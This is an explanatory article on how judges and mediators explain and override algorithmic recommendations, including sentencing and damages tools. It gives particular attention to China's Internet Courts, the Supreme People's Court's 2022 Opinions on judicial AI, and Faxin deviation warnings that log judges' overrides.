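# Explanation and human override of algorithmic recommendations in courts and mediation

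## What it means to explain or override a recommendation

Judges and mediators in many countries now use software to guide their decisions. A bail court may receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss trial. A sentencing judge may receive a range of months or a list of past cases that a program ranks as similar. A mediator may receive a figure at which the parties might settle. Some programs draft the text of a judgment. These outputs are all recommendations because a person still makes the decision. As safeguards, lawmakers and courts that allow such tools usually require that someone be able to explain the output and that a human be able to reject it. Both safeguards are less precise than they sound because "explain" and "reject" each have several meanings.

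An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. A court has convicted a man of stealing electrical goods from a shop. The court's software takes the facts a clerk has entered (the value of the goods, the man's previous convictions and the date of his guilty plea) and finds past thefts with similar entries. Most of those thefts led to sentences of 12 to 16 months, so the software suggests 14. The judge has read the file and heard the man speak. She is inclined to give 9 months, mainly because he returned the goods before anyone called the police. The software has no field for the return of goods.

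### Explanations and reasons

A system-level explanation describes how the tool works in general and is the same for every defendant. From it, the judge might learn that the software draws on ten years of theft sentences from the region, compares value, record and plea, suggests the midpoint of the range, and does poorly on thefts by employees because the database holds few of them. A case-level explanation describes why the tool produced 14 for this man. In his case, the tool matched him with 40 earlier cases, and the clerk's entry of two previous convictions raised the figure from 11. Developers have several techniques for producing such explanations, but the results are not always faithful, meaning that they may give a plausible account of the output without describing what actually produced it.

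None of this shows the man why he deserves 14 months. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The Supreme Court of Canada drew nearly the same distinction in *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), holding that a trial judge's reasons must show why the judge reached the verdict, but need not show how, in a "watch me think" fashion. These reasons are the judge's own stated grounds, which an appeal court can review. In the theft case, the judge might say that nine months is enough because the man undid most of the shop's loss, and did so before he had anything to gain from it.

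The software's range can be part of those reasons, because treating like cases alike is a legitimate ground for a sentence. A judge who settled on 14 could rely on that principle, but she would still have to explain why this theft belongs with those 40. That requires a judgment about what matters in a theft, which a similarity ranking does not supply.

### Who needs which explanation

The man needs material he can use to contest the figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability narrowly, as giving the affected person information that can support a demand to revoke a decision already made. Many explanation methods instead tell people what they could change to get a better result next time. "With one conviction fewer, the figure would have been 11" is an explanation of this second kind. It helps the man only if he also learns that the clerk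 entered two convictions and can show that a court dismissed one of the charges. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that several common methods, including counterfactual statements, have limited value for contesting a decision. It adds that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them.

A plain list of the inputs may therefore help him more than a sophisticated account of the model. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest an unrecorded input, although a complete record doesn't create a right to challenge or a procedure for doing so. Information can also be useful without explaining how the tool works. If the software had found only four close matches instead of 40, the resulting uncertainty would be a good argument against 14 months.

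European human rights law already has a rule of this kind for human experts. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) that a prosecution that withholds the technical details behind an expert report may prevent the defence from challenging it, and so upset the equality of arms between the two sides. This rule applies to sentencing tools only by analogy, but the analogy is close.

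The judge needs to know when to distrust the output. She can learn in advance from a system-level explanation that the tool is weak on employee thefts, and from a case-level explanation that a third of the 40 matches were really burglaries. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists cues that an overseer needs, such as valid confidence estimates, breaches of the field's rules, and signs that the tool's training data came from a different setting. The overseer must also notice these cues and read them correctly. The paper cautions that explanations guarantee neither understanding nor reliable intervention.

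An appeal court reviews the judge's decision, not the software, so it works mainly from the judge's reasons. It also needs to know that a recommendation existed, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a figure such as 14 months came from the evidence or from the software.

Supervisors (the court administrators or regulators who audit the tool) need to see patterns across many cases. They cannot tell from a single recommended sentence of 14 months that the software runs two months high for one district or ethnic group. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people monitor results in bulk and repair or retrain the tool, and from compliance oversight, where they enforce legal and contractual duties.

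### Why courts demand reasons

For a long time, the common law did not require judges to give reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sheppard* (2002) shows what changed. In this Newfoundland case, prosecutors charged Colin Sheppard, an unemployed carpenter, with possessing two stolen windows. No one ever found the windows, and only his former girlfriend's testimony connected him to them. The trial judge gave only one sentence of reasons for convicting him, which mentioned the testimony, the burden of proof and the credibility of witnesses without discussing any of them. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because reasons so "generic" were no reasons at all. The same reasons would have fitted almost any trial. A judgment that read "having considered similar cases, the court imposes 14 months" would have the same defect.

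In *R.E.M.* the Supreme Court of Canada said that reasons tell the parties why the judge decided as she did, make her accountable to the public, and allow effective review on appeal. The court added that writing reasons also benefits the decision itself, because it makes the judge focus on the points that matter. It quoted an American judge's observation from 1942 that a strong impression of the facts often "gives way" when the time comes to put it on paper. That benefit depends on the judge doing the writing. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the similar point that having to give reasons disciplines officials in general and exposes their decisions to review, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies this to AI.

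The standard is not severe. In *R.E.M.*, the trial judge had failed to match eleven alleged incidents to particular charges, but the Supreme Court restored the convictions because a reader could see the logical connection between the evidence and the verdict. The reason to demand the "how" from software, when courts excuse judges from giving it, is probably that a judge gives a "why" that others can test against the evidence and the law. The tool gives no "why", so they can check only how it produced the number.

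Reasons are also read by people who did not study law. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the British judge Robert Megarry used to teach students that the most important person in court was the litigant who was going to lose. That litigant has to decide whether to appeal, perhaps without a lawyer. In *Sheppard*, the Supreme Court of Canada asks for a decision that is "reasonably intelligible to the parties". The European Court of Human Rights observes that reasons show the parties that the judge heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result. A table of feature weights could satisfy an auditor without helping the man in the theft case understand why he is going to prison.

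### What makes an override real

An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The rate depends on what counts as a departure. If the software suggests 14 months, nine months is an override by any definition, but 13 months departs from the suggested figure while staying inside the recommended range. Agreement is ambiguous too, since a judge who gives 14 months may have deferred to the software or may have chosen that figure anyway. Researchers have measured override rates most closely for American bail scores.

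A formal power to disagree with a recommendation can have little practical effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It calls a choice that makes no difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. On this account, a judge must meet all four conditions to oversee an algorithmic recommendation effectively.

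To override a recommendation, a judge needs the authority to make the nine months she enters the actual sentence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as requiring the ability to override, not just the presence of a human. The judge also needs time, because checking 40 matched cases at five minutes each takes more than three hours, and a judge with twenty hearings that day will check none.

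She needs information that the machine lacks. If she sees only the clerk's entries, she can do little more than redo the same calculation less consistently, although she might catch an entry that makes no sense. Here she has the returned goods, and she has heard the man in person.

Disagreeing with a recommendation must also carry no penalty. The European Court of Human Rights treats this as part of judicial independence, which requires that judges be free of pressure from colleagues and from those who run the court, including its president. Pressure can be milder than an instruction. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A court might also let a judge accept the recommended 14 months with one click but require a written explanation and a superior's approval for 9. Explanations are useful here for the same reasons as in judgments generally,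 but requiring them only from judges who disagree discourages disagreement. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove that imbalance. Auditing creates a harder conflict, because the log that lets a supervisor find faults in the tool also lets a court president rank judges by how often they disagree with it.

Where these conditions fail, the judge carries the responsibility for a sentence that she had no practical means of changing.

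### Deferring too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as one otherwise would. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A judge with this bias approves the recommended 14 months without asking about the returned goods.

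Anchoring occurs when a number seen first influences a later judgment, even though the number deserves little weight. An anchored judge may read the whole file, firmly reject a recommendation of 14, and give 11 when she would have given 9 without seeing the recommendation. Her decision counts as an override, so a high override rate does not rule out a strong influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites controlled experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring. It also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found signs of anchoring in real sentences by studying errors that people had made in calculating guideline ranges. Recommendations from people can also influence judges. In a 1975 investigation covered by the review, judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but appeared to follow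 the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

People also make the opposite mistake of disregarding good advice. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. Legal writers have worried more about automation bias, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence of over-reliance in the courts studied so far. Those courts are overwhelmingly American and use only a few risk tools.

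### When an override should help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that makes the trade-off easier to see. Let Y be the outcome being predicted, such as whether a released defendant will miss a court date. The machine uses recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and criminal history, to produce a prediction, f(X). The judge uses X and unrecorded facts, U, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. She is also affected by noise, ε, such as her own fatigue or a defendant's manner that seems informative but predicts little. Her prediction is g(X, U, ε). The functions f and g represent how the machine and the judge turn information into predictions.

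An override should help when it brings in U and harm when it brings in ε. The theft case illustrates this, assuming the clerk's entries are correct and the software weighs them properly. The software recommends 14 months and the judge wants to give 9. If the returned goods justify four of the five months' difference and the fifth comes from the defendant's sympathetic face, the right sentence is 10 months, so the judge is off by one month and the software by four. If the returned goods justify only one month and the other four are noise, the right sentence is 13 months, so the judge is off by four months and the software by one.

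The same reasoning extends to many cases. In each case, the unrecorded facts are worth u months and noise shifts the judge's figure by e months. Always following the software therefore leaves an error of u, while always following the judge leaves an error of e. If u and e each average zero and are unrelated, overrides reduce the average squared error when u varies more from case to case than e does. If they vary equally, the best estimate is halfway between the two figures, at 11.5 months. Whether a judge who moves from 9 towards 14 has fallen for an anchor therefore depends on how much weight the 14 deserved.

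Judges may also use U less than they believe. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

The notation fits forecasts better than prison sentences. A court can later check whether a defendant appeared, but no later event will show whether the thief deserved 9 months or 14. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores for their review partly because the outcomes are comparatively clear, and they say the proper size of a damages award is much harder to measure. For a sentence or a settlement figure, the "right" answer can only mean something like the figure that careful colleagues would reach after hearing everything. Judges also pursue aims besides prediction, such as deterrence and retribution, so a judge who fully accepts a forecast can still have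 good grounds to depart from a recommendation based on it.

Within those limits, an explanation can also improve an override. The judge cannot observe how much of her five-month departure is noise, but a faithful case-level explanation lets her check whether her reason for it lies in U at all. If she is taking two months off for the early guilty plea, and the software has already matched the man with others who pleaded early, she is counting the plea twice. If the explanation shows that the 14-month recommendation rests on two convictions, but the file shows only one, the starting point drops to 11 months before she considers the returned goods.

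## China's Internet Courts and the 2022 rules on judicial AI

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, made both safeguards part of national court policy in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Opinions reserve decisions for judges, let users decline the software's help, and require that the software's logic be open to inspection. But if the theft case had come before a Chinese court, the Opinions would not have entitled the man to learn why the software suggested 14 months, or even that it had made a suggestion.

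Heavy caseloads explain much of the interest in such software. Chinese courts took on 37.486 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature. *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the average judge's yearly load rose from 20 cases in 1981 to 85 in 2015.

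### The three Internet Courts

The Internet Courts are trial courts that hear disputes arising online and conduct nearly all their business online. The first opened in August 2017 in Hangzhou, home of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018. According to *China's E-Justice Revolution*, the Hangzhou court had 20 full-time judges and took 12,074 cases in its first year. Hearings averaged 28 minutes and cases took 38 days from filing to finish, compared with two hours and 76 days for ordinary civil cases. Part of that gap is probably because disputes over online purchases tend to be small and leave a written record. In 2023 the three courts handled 70,635 cases and held 99.71% of hearings remotely, according to official figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN in *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*.

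At first the courts heard eleven types of dispute, mostly everyday matters such as online shopping, small loans and copyright. The Supreme People's Court changed the list from 1 November 2025. Zhang (2025), in *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*, reports that the Internet Courts gained disputes over data, personal information and privacy, virtual property, and unfair competition online. They kept shopping contracts, online service contracts, domain names and public-interest suits brought by prosecutors. Loans, copyright, defective products and ordinary claims over reputation went to other local courts. According to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025), the stated aim was to let the Internet Courts concentrate on new and complex cases.

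The change affects how useful a recommendation can be. Software that ranks past cases by similarity can draw on many cases when a borrower defaults on a small online loan, but far fewer when two companies dispute who owns a set of data. The Internet Courts have therefore given up many of the cases in which past decisions would best support a recommendation, and taken on cases in which a judge has more reason to doubt one.

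### Working tools and a demonstration

Much of the automation in these courts produces no recommendation. Speech recognition software transcribes hearings. Blockchain platforms check whether electronic evidence has changed. Hangzhou built its platform with Alibaba, Beijing with the search company Baidu, and Guangzhou with the retailer JD.com. When someone deposits a file, the system computes a short code from its contents and stores copies of the code with several institutions. If the file later produces the same code in court, nobody has altered it since the deposit. The check cannot show whether the file was genuine when it was deposited, or what it proves. Judges also rarely considered blockchain evidence at first. *China's E-Justice Revolution* counts only about 400 cases in which they did so, across all Chinese courts, between June 2018 and December 2019.

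Similar-case push recommends past decisions to a judge when software ranks them as similar to the current case. The Supreme People's Court launched a national system in January 2018, which compares cases by their legal nature, facts, points in dispute and applicable law. Official media put its accuracy at 63.7% overall and 85.5% for the ten most common types of civil and criminal case. *China's E-Justice Revolution* reports that judges and parties disliked the system and that it was too crude to be useful. The accuracy figures are from 2018, so they are weak evidence about the tools judges have now. Courts have since begun using software to draft judgments as well. CGTN describes a judge in an ordinary court in Kunshan who generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click.

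The best-known tool from the Internet Courts is the "AI judge", which journalists saw at a demonstration in Hangzhou in 2019. In a pretrial meeting described in AFP's *Chinese Digital Courts*, a black-robed figure on a screen asked whether the defendant objected to the plaintiff's blockchain evidence, and a person answered that there was no objection. Officials explained that human judges monitored the proceedings and made the major rulings. The figure was reading out a procedural checklist, which involves no judgment about who should win. It is unclear how often the court used it in real hearings. *China's E-Justice Revolution* calls reports that AI was replacing Chinese judges "quite misleading".

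The article raises a stronger concern about who supplies the technology. An Alibaba subsidiary, Gongdao Network Technology, supports the Hangzhou court's systems, and Alibaba is a party to most of the online disputes the court resolves. Even a fair tool would look suspect to someone suing Alibaba, so the court has a particular reason to let outsiders examine its software.

### Where the duty to explain comes from

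The Internet Courts can make their own procedural rules, as Hangzhou did in 2018 for electronic evidence. None of the three appears to have published a rule on explaining AI outputs, though one may exist, since local court rules can be hard to find. The main source of the duty to explain them is therefore the Opinions, which apply to all courts.

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions have modest legal rank. China Justice Observer, a legal database, classes them as "judicial policy" and lists them as still valid. The court's rules on online litigation are a judicial interpretation, which functions as law in practice although the legislature did not enact it. A litigant relying on the Opinions would probably be in a weaker position than one relying on those rules. The AI guidelines the court released in September 2026 are unlikely to help. According to MLex's *China top court issues first AI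 dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), they deal with lawsuits about AI, covering matters such as fault and platform liability.

### Article 5: who may decline

Article 5 of the Opinions forbids AI to decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, and responsibility rests with whoever makes the decision. In the theft case, the 14-month figure could become the sentence only if the judge adopted it, and she would be responsible if it was wrong.

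The 2022 rules allow AI results to serve as a reference for adjudication "or judicial supervision and management", so the judge's superiors may also consult the 14-month recommendation. Article 10 supports software that warns when a judgment departs from the usual range.

Article 5 ends by giving every kind of user the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. For a judge, this goes further than a power to override a recommendation, because she can refuse to see it at all. Refusing also protects her from anchoring, which may still affect her decision if she sees the recommendation and disagrees with it.

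A judge may find it hard to use her right to refuse the software's suggestions. *China's E-Justice Revolution* quotes a 2017 Supreme People's Court opinion that told courts at every level to set up a "mandatory search mechanism" for similar cases. The national system allows manual searches, so a judge could meet that duty without the automatic suggestions, but few judges with a full docket would. Even if she refuses to read the software's list, the court's management system may still compare her draft with it.

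The Supreme People's Court does not define "user". Article 4 provides for equal access for all groups of users just after it mentions people who need help to take part in proceedings, so the word probably covers litigants as well as judges. A litigant can stop using the question-and-answer services that Article 11 supports, and one facing the on-screen judge in Hangzhou could presumably ask for a human.

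But a litigant can use a right to leave an interaction only if he is part of one. The man in the theft case never deals with the sentencing software, because a clerk enters the facts and the judge reads the result. On the most natural reading, the choice to use the tool belongs to the judge. A litigant may thus be able to stop dealing with an avatar that reads out routine questions, but not stop the judge from consulting a list of similar cases that could change the sentence.

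### Article 6: who may examine the system

Article 6 covers explanation. It first requires four aspects of a system to be open to review, assessment and registration in a way that is interpretable, testable and verifiable: how it collects and manages data, how it interprets legal language, how it reaches the inferences that assist a judgment, and how it interacts with the people it serves.

The Opinions do not define "interpretable", "testable" or "verifiable", but the theft case suggests what each might require. An interpretable system would let a reviewer follow how the second conviction raised the figure from 11 months to 14. A testable one would let her enter two invented thefts that differ only in district and see whether the recommendation changes. A verifiable one would let her confirm that the version running in court is the one she tested and that it behaves as documented. A system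 that met all three of these demanding requirements would also let a reviewer produce a case-level explanation for any defendant.

The restriction is on who can carry out the review. The court's English translation has "relevant authoritative entities", while the Chinese text, the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), has 相关责任主体, which is closer to "relevant responsible bodies". Neither version lists them. Article 20 mentions judicial AI ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments, so the likely candidates are committees, court administrators and technical assessors. The phrase is unlikely to include a defendant or his lawyer, because the word for "responsible" is the one Article 5 uses for the judge's accountability, and a defendant has no responsibility for the court's software.

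Article 6 then adds a duty to state the functions, performance and limits of each AI product in an easily understood way. This explains the system as a whole. In the English translation, the duty applies when products "are used", which might suggest a new statement in every case. The Chinese phrase, 投入应用时, means when they go into service, which sounds more like a general statement that accompanies the product. The article does not specify who should receive it. Even if the court published the statement, the defendant would not know which facts about him the software had used.

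At the end of the article, the court sets a goal that the results of AI should be "traceable", meaning that somebody can follow them back to their inputs. That comes close to a case-level explanation, but the article doesn't give anyone in particular a right to trace a result.

The interpretability requirement may also have been partly an aspiration, because the Supreme People's Court was also organising research into how to build interpretable systems. In Article 16 it lists "interpretable retrieval and reasoning" models among the core technologies that researchers should work on. A similar-case push is a form of retrieval.

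The Opinions therefore give litigants no right to an explanation of the software's recommendation in their own case. They also impose no express duty to tell litigants that the judge received a recommendation. Litigants still get the judge's own reasons, but these need not mention the software.

### What parties consent to

The rules on online litigation contain much stronger notice and consent requirements. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021), a court must obtain the parties' consent before it conducts a case online, and must tell them about the procedure, their rights and obligations, and the legal consequences. Consent to one step does not carry over to the next. If one side agrees and the other refuses, the court can proceed online with the first and offline with the second. A party may withdraw consent within a reasonable time before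 the step takes place, unless the court finds something improper such as deliberate delay. The Chinese version, *人民法院在线诉讼规则* (2021), also forbids courts to impose online litigation in disguised form, which the English translation does not convey.

By contrast, the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于互联网法院审理案件若干问题的规定* (2018) directs the Internet Courts to conduct cases online as a general rule, with some steps offline if a party applies or the case requires it. The 2021 rules take precedence over earlier interpretations on online litigation, so their stronger consent requirement should prevail where it conflicts with the 2018 provisions.

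All of this concerns the format of the proceedings. None of the 2021 rules mentions AI or the tools a judge uses. A party can receive a full explanation of video hearings and agree to one without being told about similar-case software.

A party who insists on a paper file and a physical courtroom may still have the case processed by the court's software. The Supreme People's Court's *Online Operation Rules of the People's Courts* (2022) describe separate systems for parties and judges. Parties file documents, mediate and attend hearings through services on the public internet. Judges work on a closed court or government network, where they receive similar cases and help with drafting and sentencing. Article 33 lets parties move from online to offline proceedings, but the court must then digitise the offline material and upload it to its information system. Under Article 20, courts may use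 these electronic files for information retrieval and assisted drafting.

The 2021 rules treat blockchain evidence differently. Article 16 lets a court presume that a file has not changed since its deposit if the technical check succeeds. A party may challenge that presumption with reasonable grounds, and the Supreme People's Court lists what the judge must then consider, including whether the other side has an interest in the platform and improperly interfered with it. The party may also argue that the file was false before it was deposited, and may apply for an expert to give an opinion on technical questions. Chinese procedure thus already gives litigants a workable way to contest a technical output, but it covers only evidence that the parties submit and not recommendations that the judge receives.

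### The case for explaining to supervisors

One good reason to direct explanations at supervisors is corruption, which the Opinions mention in their general objectives and in Article 10. A favour is hard to detect in a single case. A judge who gives a thief nine months where 14 is usual can write sensible reasons about returned goods. A supervisor who compares her last 300 theft sentences may notice that one lawyer's clients always do well. Individual litigants don't have those 300 cases to compare, and the client who benefits will not complain.

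Consistency is another reason. Lim and Akdemir (2026) note in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that basic-level courts in China's less developed regions often lack judges with formal legal education. Defendants there may gain more from a tool that shows the judge how other courts have ruled than from an explanation they would struggle to use. Auditing can also protect people who would never bring a challenge, because fixing the software benefits every later defendant.

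Official policy follows this reasoning closely. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, analysed court plans, regulations and white papers, and found that these documents associate fairness with internal accountability, visibility to the public and, above all, consistent procedure. The reforms followed what they describe as a serious credibility crisis in the courts around 2012, so it is understandable that closer checks on judges were a priority.

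### Two meanings of transparency

Lim and Akdemir compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They argue that "transparency" in the common law courts means disclosure and reasons that allow a party to contest a decision, whereas in China it means making the courts' work visible, to the public through hearings and judgments and to supervisors through a detailed record of what each judge did.

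Faxin 2.0, a national platform from 2020, shows judges similar cases, relevant law and typical ranges for sentences or damages. It reportedly records every search, acceptance and override under the judge's name and passes the record to performance dashboards. The parties see the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, but not why the software treated certain cases as similar, how it weighted their features, or what range it suggested.

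The evidence for the logging is weaker than for the rest. Lim and Akdemir cite a Supreme People's Court white paper from 2019, the year before Faxin 2.0 appeared, so the paper is better evidence of what the court intended than of what the platform does. They acknowledge that practice may differ from official accounts, and that judges may satisfy the metrics without really engaging with the recommendations. The argument about litigants depends less on the white paper because it matches the text of Article 6.

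Lim and Akdemir largely concede that common law courts do little better than Chinese ones, since American courts have accepted statistics on a risk tool's overall accuracy without requiring the developer to disclose its formula. But defendants in those cases knew there was a score and could argue about it, whereas a Chinese litigant may not know there is anything to dispute.

The defender could add that a litigant can still put his case to the judge. Lim and Akdemir contend that being heard in China often means taking part in a state-run workflow that puts submissions into preset fields. However, Article 22 of the online litigation rules formally protects the right to present evidence, examine it and debate. The man in the theft case could tell the judge about the returned goods, but not that the software had ignored them, because he would not know about the software.

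The man's ignorance of what was entered also weakens the consistency the design is meant to provide. If the clerk wrongly entered a second conviction, an audit could find no fault in the software, because it handled two convictions correctly. The man would spot the mistake at once if he saw the entry. Until someone corrects it, the system treats him like offenders with a worse record.

The argument from corruption depends on who is applying the pressure. A court president can use the same log to catch judges who take bribes or to identify judges who resist pressure. Papagianneas and Junius conclude that automation makes justice "fairer" in the official sense partly because it strengthens the party-state's ability to intervene when it chooses, and they suggest that this may be a purpose of the reform. Lim and Akdemir add that officials screen the database of past judgments and leave out some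 controversial ones. Consistency then means agreement with the judgments that officials chose to include, and those officials are unlikely to scrutinize their own choices closely.

The kind of transparency Lim and Akdemir prefer also has a weakness, because it needs someone willing and able to use it. Few people will study a similarity ranking over a refund for a pair of shoes, and in such disputes a competent audit probably does more good than a right that almost nobody exercises. The case for the right is stronger when the stakes justify the effort, as in a criminal trial, or when there are too few past decisions for supervisors to find a pattern. Since November 2025, past decisions have been scarce for many of the new disputes that the Internet Courts hear.

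Courts could combine the two approaches by keeping their audits and also giving each party the facts entered about them and the list of matched cases. This would add work in a system with 37 million cases a year, since some litigants would dispute every match. Courts would not have to disclose the source code, and they could use the existing rules on blockchain evidence as a model for handling objections.

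## Deviation warnings and sentencing suggestions in Chinese courts

Faxin 2.0, the national platform that shows Chinese judges similar cases, also checks their draft judgments. As Lim and Akdemir describe it, the platform compares a draft with the range it found in similar cases and raises a deviation warning if the draft departs materially from that range. The judge can still override the recommendation, but the platform logs the event to her account, so her superiors will know, and a supervisor may review the case.

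### One damages award, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a delivery rider knocks down a violin teacher, who breaks her wrist and sues him. Faxin, a platform that runs inside the court's electronic case-handling system, sends the judge past judgments on similar injuries, the relevant law and a range of awards, say 40,000 to 60,000 yuan. The software matches cases by recurring patterns and does not extract the legal principle that decided each one. If most past claimants with broken wrists worked in offices, the range mainly reflects what the injury costs an office worker rather than a violin teacher.

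At the hearing the judge learns that the teacher can no longer play, and she drafts an award of 90,000 yuan. The platform issues a warning, records it with the time and her name, and queues the case for a superior. She might cut the award to 60,000 to clear the warning, or keep it at 90,000 and try to persuade the superior. Lim and Akdemir do not specify what a superior who is not persuaded can do.

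The teacher and the rider see none of this, only the judgment and its ordinary reasons. The teacher loses most if the judge gives way, because the judgment will then contain reasons for 60,000 yuan, and an appeal court cannot tell from them that the judge who heard her thought 90,000 was right. If the judge holds firm, the rider loses out because he never gets to argue that her wrist injury is similar to those in the other cases.

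The warning also detects only awards that are far from past awards. A judge who enters 50,000 yuan without reading the medical evidence receives no warning, because the software does not measure how carefully the judge decided. It therefore does not detect automation bias, although it draws attention to overrides.

The evidence for both the warnings and the logging is the 2019 white paper, so these steps are how the system was designed to work. Individual courts may follow the design loosely or not at all.

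### What the rules require

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions list the automatic recommendation of similar cases in Article 8, among the tools that help judges handle cases. Article 10 lists deviation warnings under court management, along with automatic monitoring for irregular conduct and controls on corruption risk. Courts can thus use the same past cases to help a judge research a decision and to help her managers assess it.

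Article 10 does not set a threshold for a warning, specify who receives it, or require the judge to respond. The threshold matters a good deal. Suppose past awards for an injury are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 yuan, and the software treats the middle 80%, from 10,000 to 90,000, as normal. It will flag one award in five even if all of them are correct. Suppose also that every judge who receives a warning changes the award to the midpoint, 50,000, which is an extreme assumption. In the next batch of judgments, the middle 80% will run only from 20,000 to 80,000, although the injuries have not changed. Lim and Akdemir warn of such a loop, in which the software learns from approved rulings, recommends similar ones, and then learns from the results.

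Earlier guidance from the Supreme People's Court, issued in July 2020 and summarised in the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), sets out when judges must search for similar cases. They must do so when someone proposes to send the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee, when the governing principles are unclear or unsettled, or when a court president or division head demands a search. A vague final category covers "other relevant circumstances". The violin teacher's claim would probably need no search unless a superior asked for one.

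A judge searching for similar cases starts with the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Cases, then checks that court's other model cases and judgments, then cases from provincial high courts, and finally those from the next higher court and her own. She may stop at the first category that contains a match. She should follow a Guiding Case unless it conflicts with newer law, but she only has to treat the other cases as material to consider. She is personally responsible for the accuracy of the search, whatever software she used.

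If a party or prosecutor cites a Guiding Case, the guidance also requires the court to state in its written reasons whether it referred to that case, and why. For any other case, the court may respond by "explanation" or similar means. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's commentary, *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), takes this to include remarks before, during or after the hearing. It predicts that most replies will be oral, because Chinese judges are held personally responsible for errors and want to reduce their risk.

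The violin teacher could therefore find a judgment about an injured musician herself and make the court respond to it. If the judgment came from a neighbouring district court, the court might respond with a sentence spoken at the hearing. She could not make it respond to the cases its software had found, because she would not know which they were. When the guidance requires a search, the judge must record the platform, the method and how the results were used. That record goes into the trial report or a separate report in the court's file, and the commentary notes that parties and their lawyers cannot read trial reports. Another contributor to the Supreme People's Court Monitor argues that China's top court wanted internal administrative consistency more than a system of precedent. The duties are consistent with that argument, since the fullest account of the search stays inside the court.

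### The claim that judges must justify every rejection

In 2022 the international press reported a much stricter rule. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Supreme People's Court required judges to follow the AI's advice or put a written justification in the case documents. According to a column by the retired American judge Curtis Karnow, the court itself announced that judges must consult the AI on every case. If this were right, judges throughout China would have had to explain every override.

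The Decoder relied on a South China Morning Post story by Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, which reported that AI had a role in every verdict. The story drew on a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre. That paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), is mostly about engineering. It explains how to connect tens of thousands of separate court information systems, and it states no duty to consult AI or to justify rejecting its recommendations.

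Xu and colleagues say that court systems reach the desktops of all judges in China and can help through nearly the whole process. The functions they list include recommending similar cases, generating documents and "intelligent error correction for judicial documents". The availability of these tools does not mean that judges use them in every verdict. The error correction is listed alongside file cataloguing and drafting, and nothing in the article indicates that it changes the outcome of a case.

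The newspaper also overstated other figures from Xu and colleagues. They claim that the systems can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but the newspaper reported a cut of over a third in judges' average workload. They estimated that the public saved 200,000 person-years in travel from 2019 to 2021. The newspaper reported this as 1.7 billion working hours, which is about right only if a person works 24 hours a day, every day of the year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the saving would be 400 million hours.

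The written-justification claim may come from another source, such as a local rule or an interview with a judge. It may also overstate the 2020 guidance, which does require written answers about Guiding Cases and records of some searches. Xu's article does not support it as a national rule, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the Opinions, issued that December, which lets users decline AI help. The official position has not changed since. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature in March 2026 that AI should keep its assistive role.

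### What happens inside the courts

Some judges nevertheless seem to work under a rule close to the one in the press reports. Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that when a draft triggers a deviation alert, the judge must justify the departure to court leadership before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In a court in Jiangsu, where software drafts whole judgments from templates, judges spoke of "multiple-choice justice" that left them little room for their own views.

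Luo calls similar-case retrieval mandatory, which goes further than the 2020 guidance. Both can be right, because local courts can require more than the national minimum. Luo's short account doesn't report how many courts require a justification or how many drafts leaders sent back, so it is good evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

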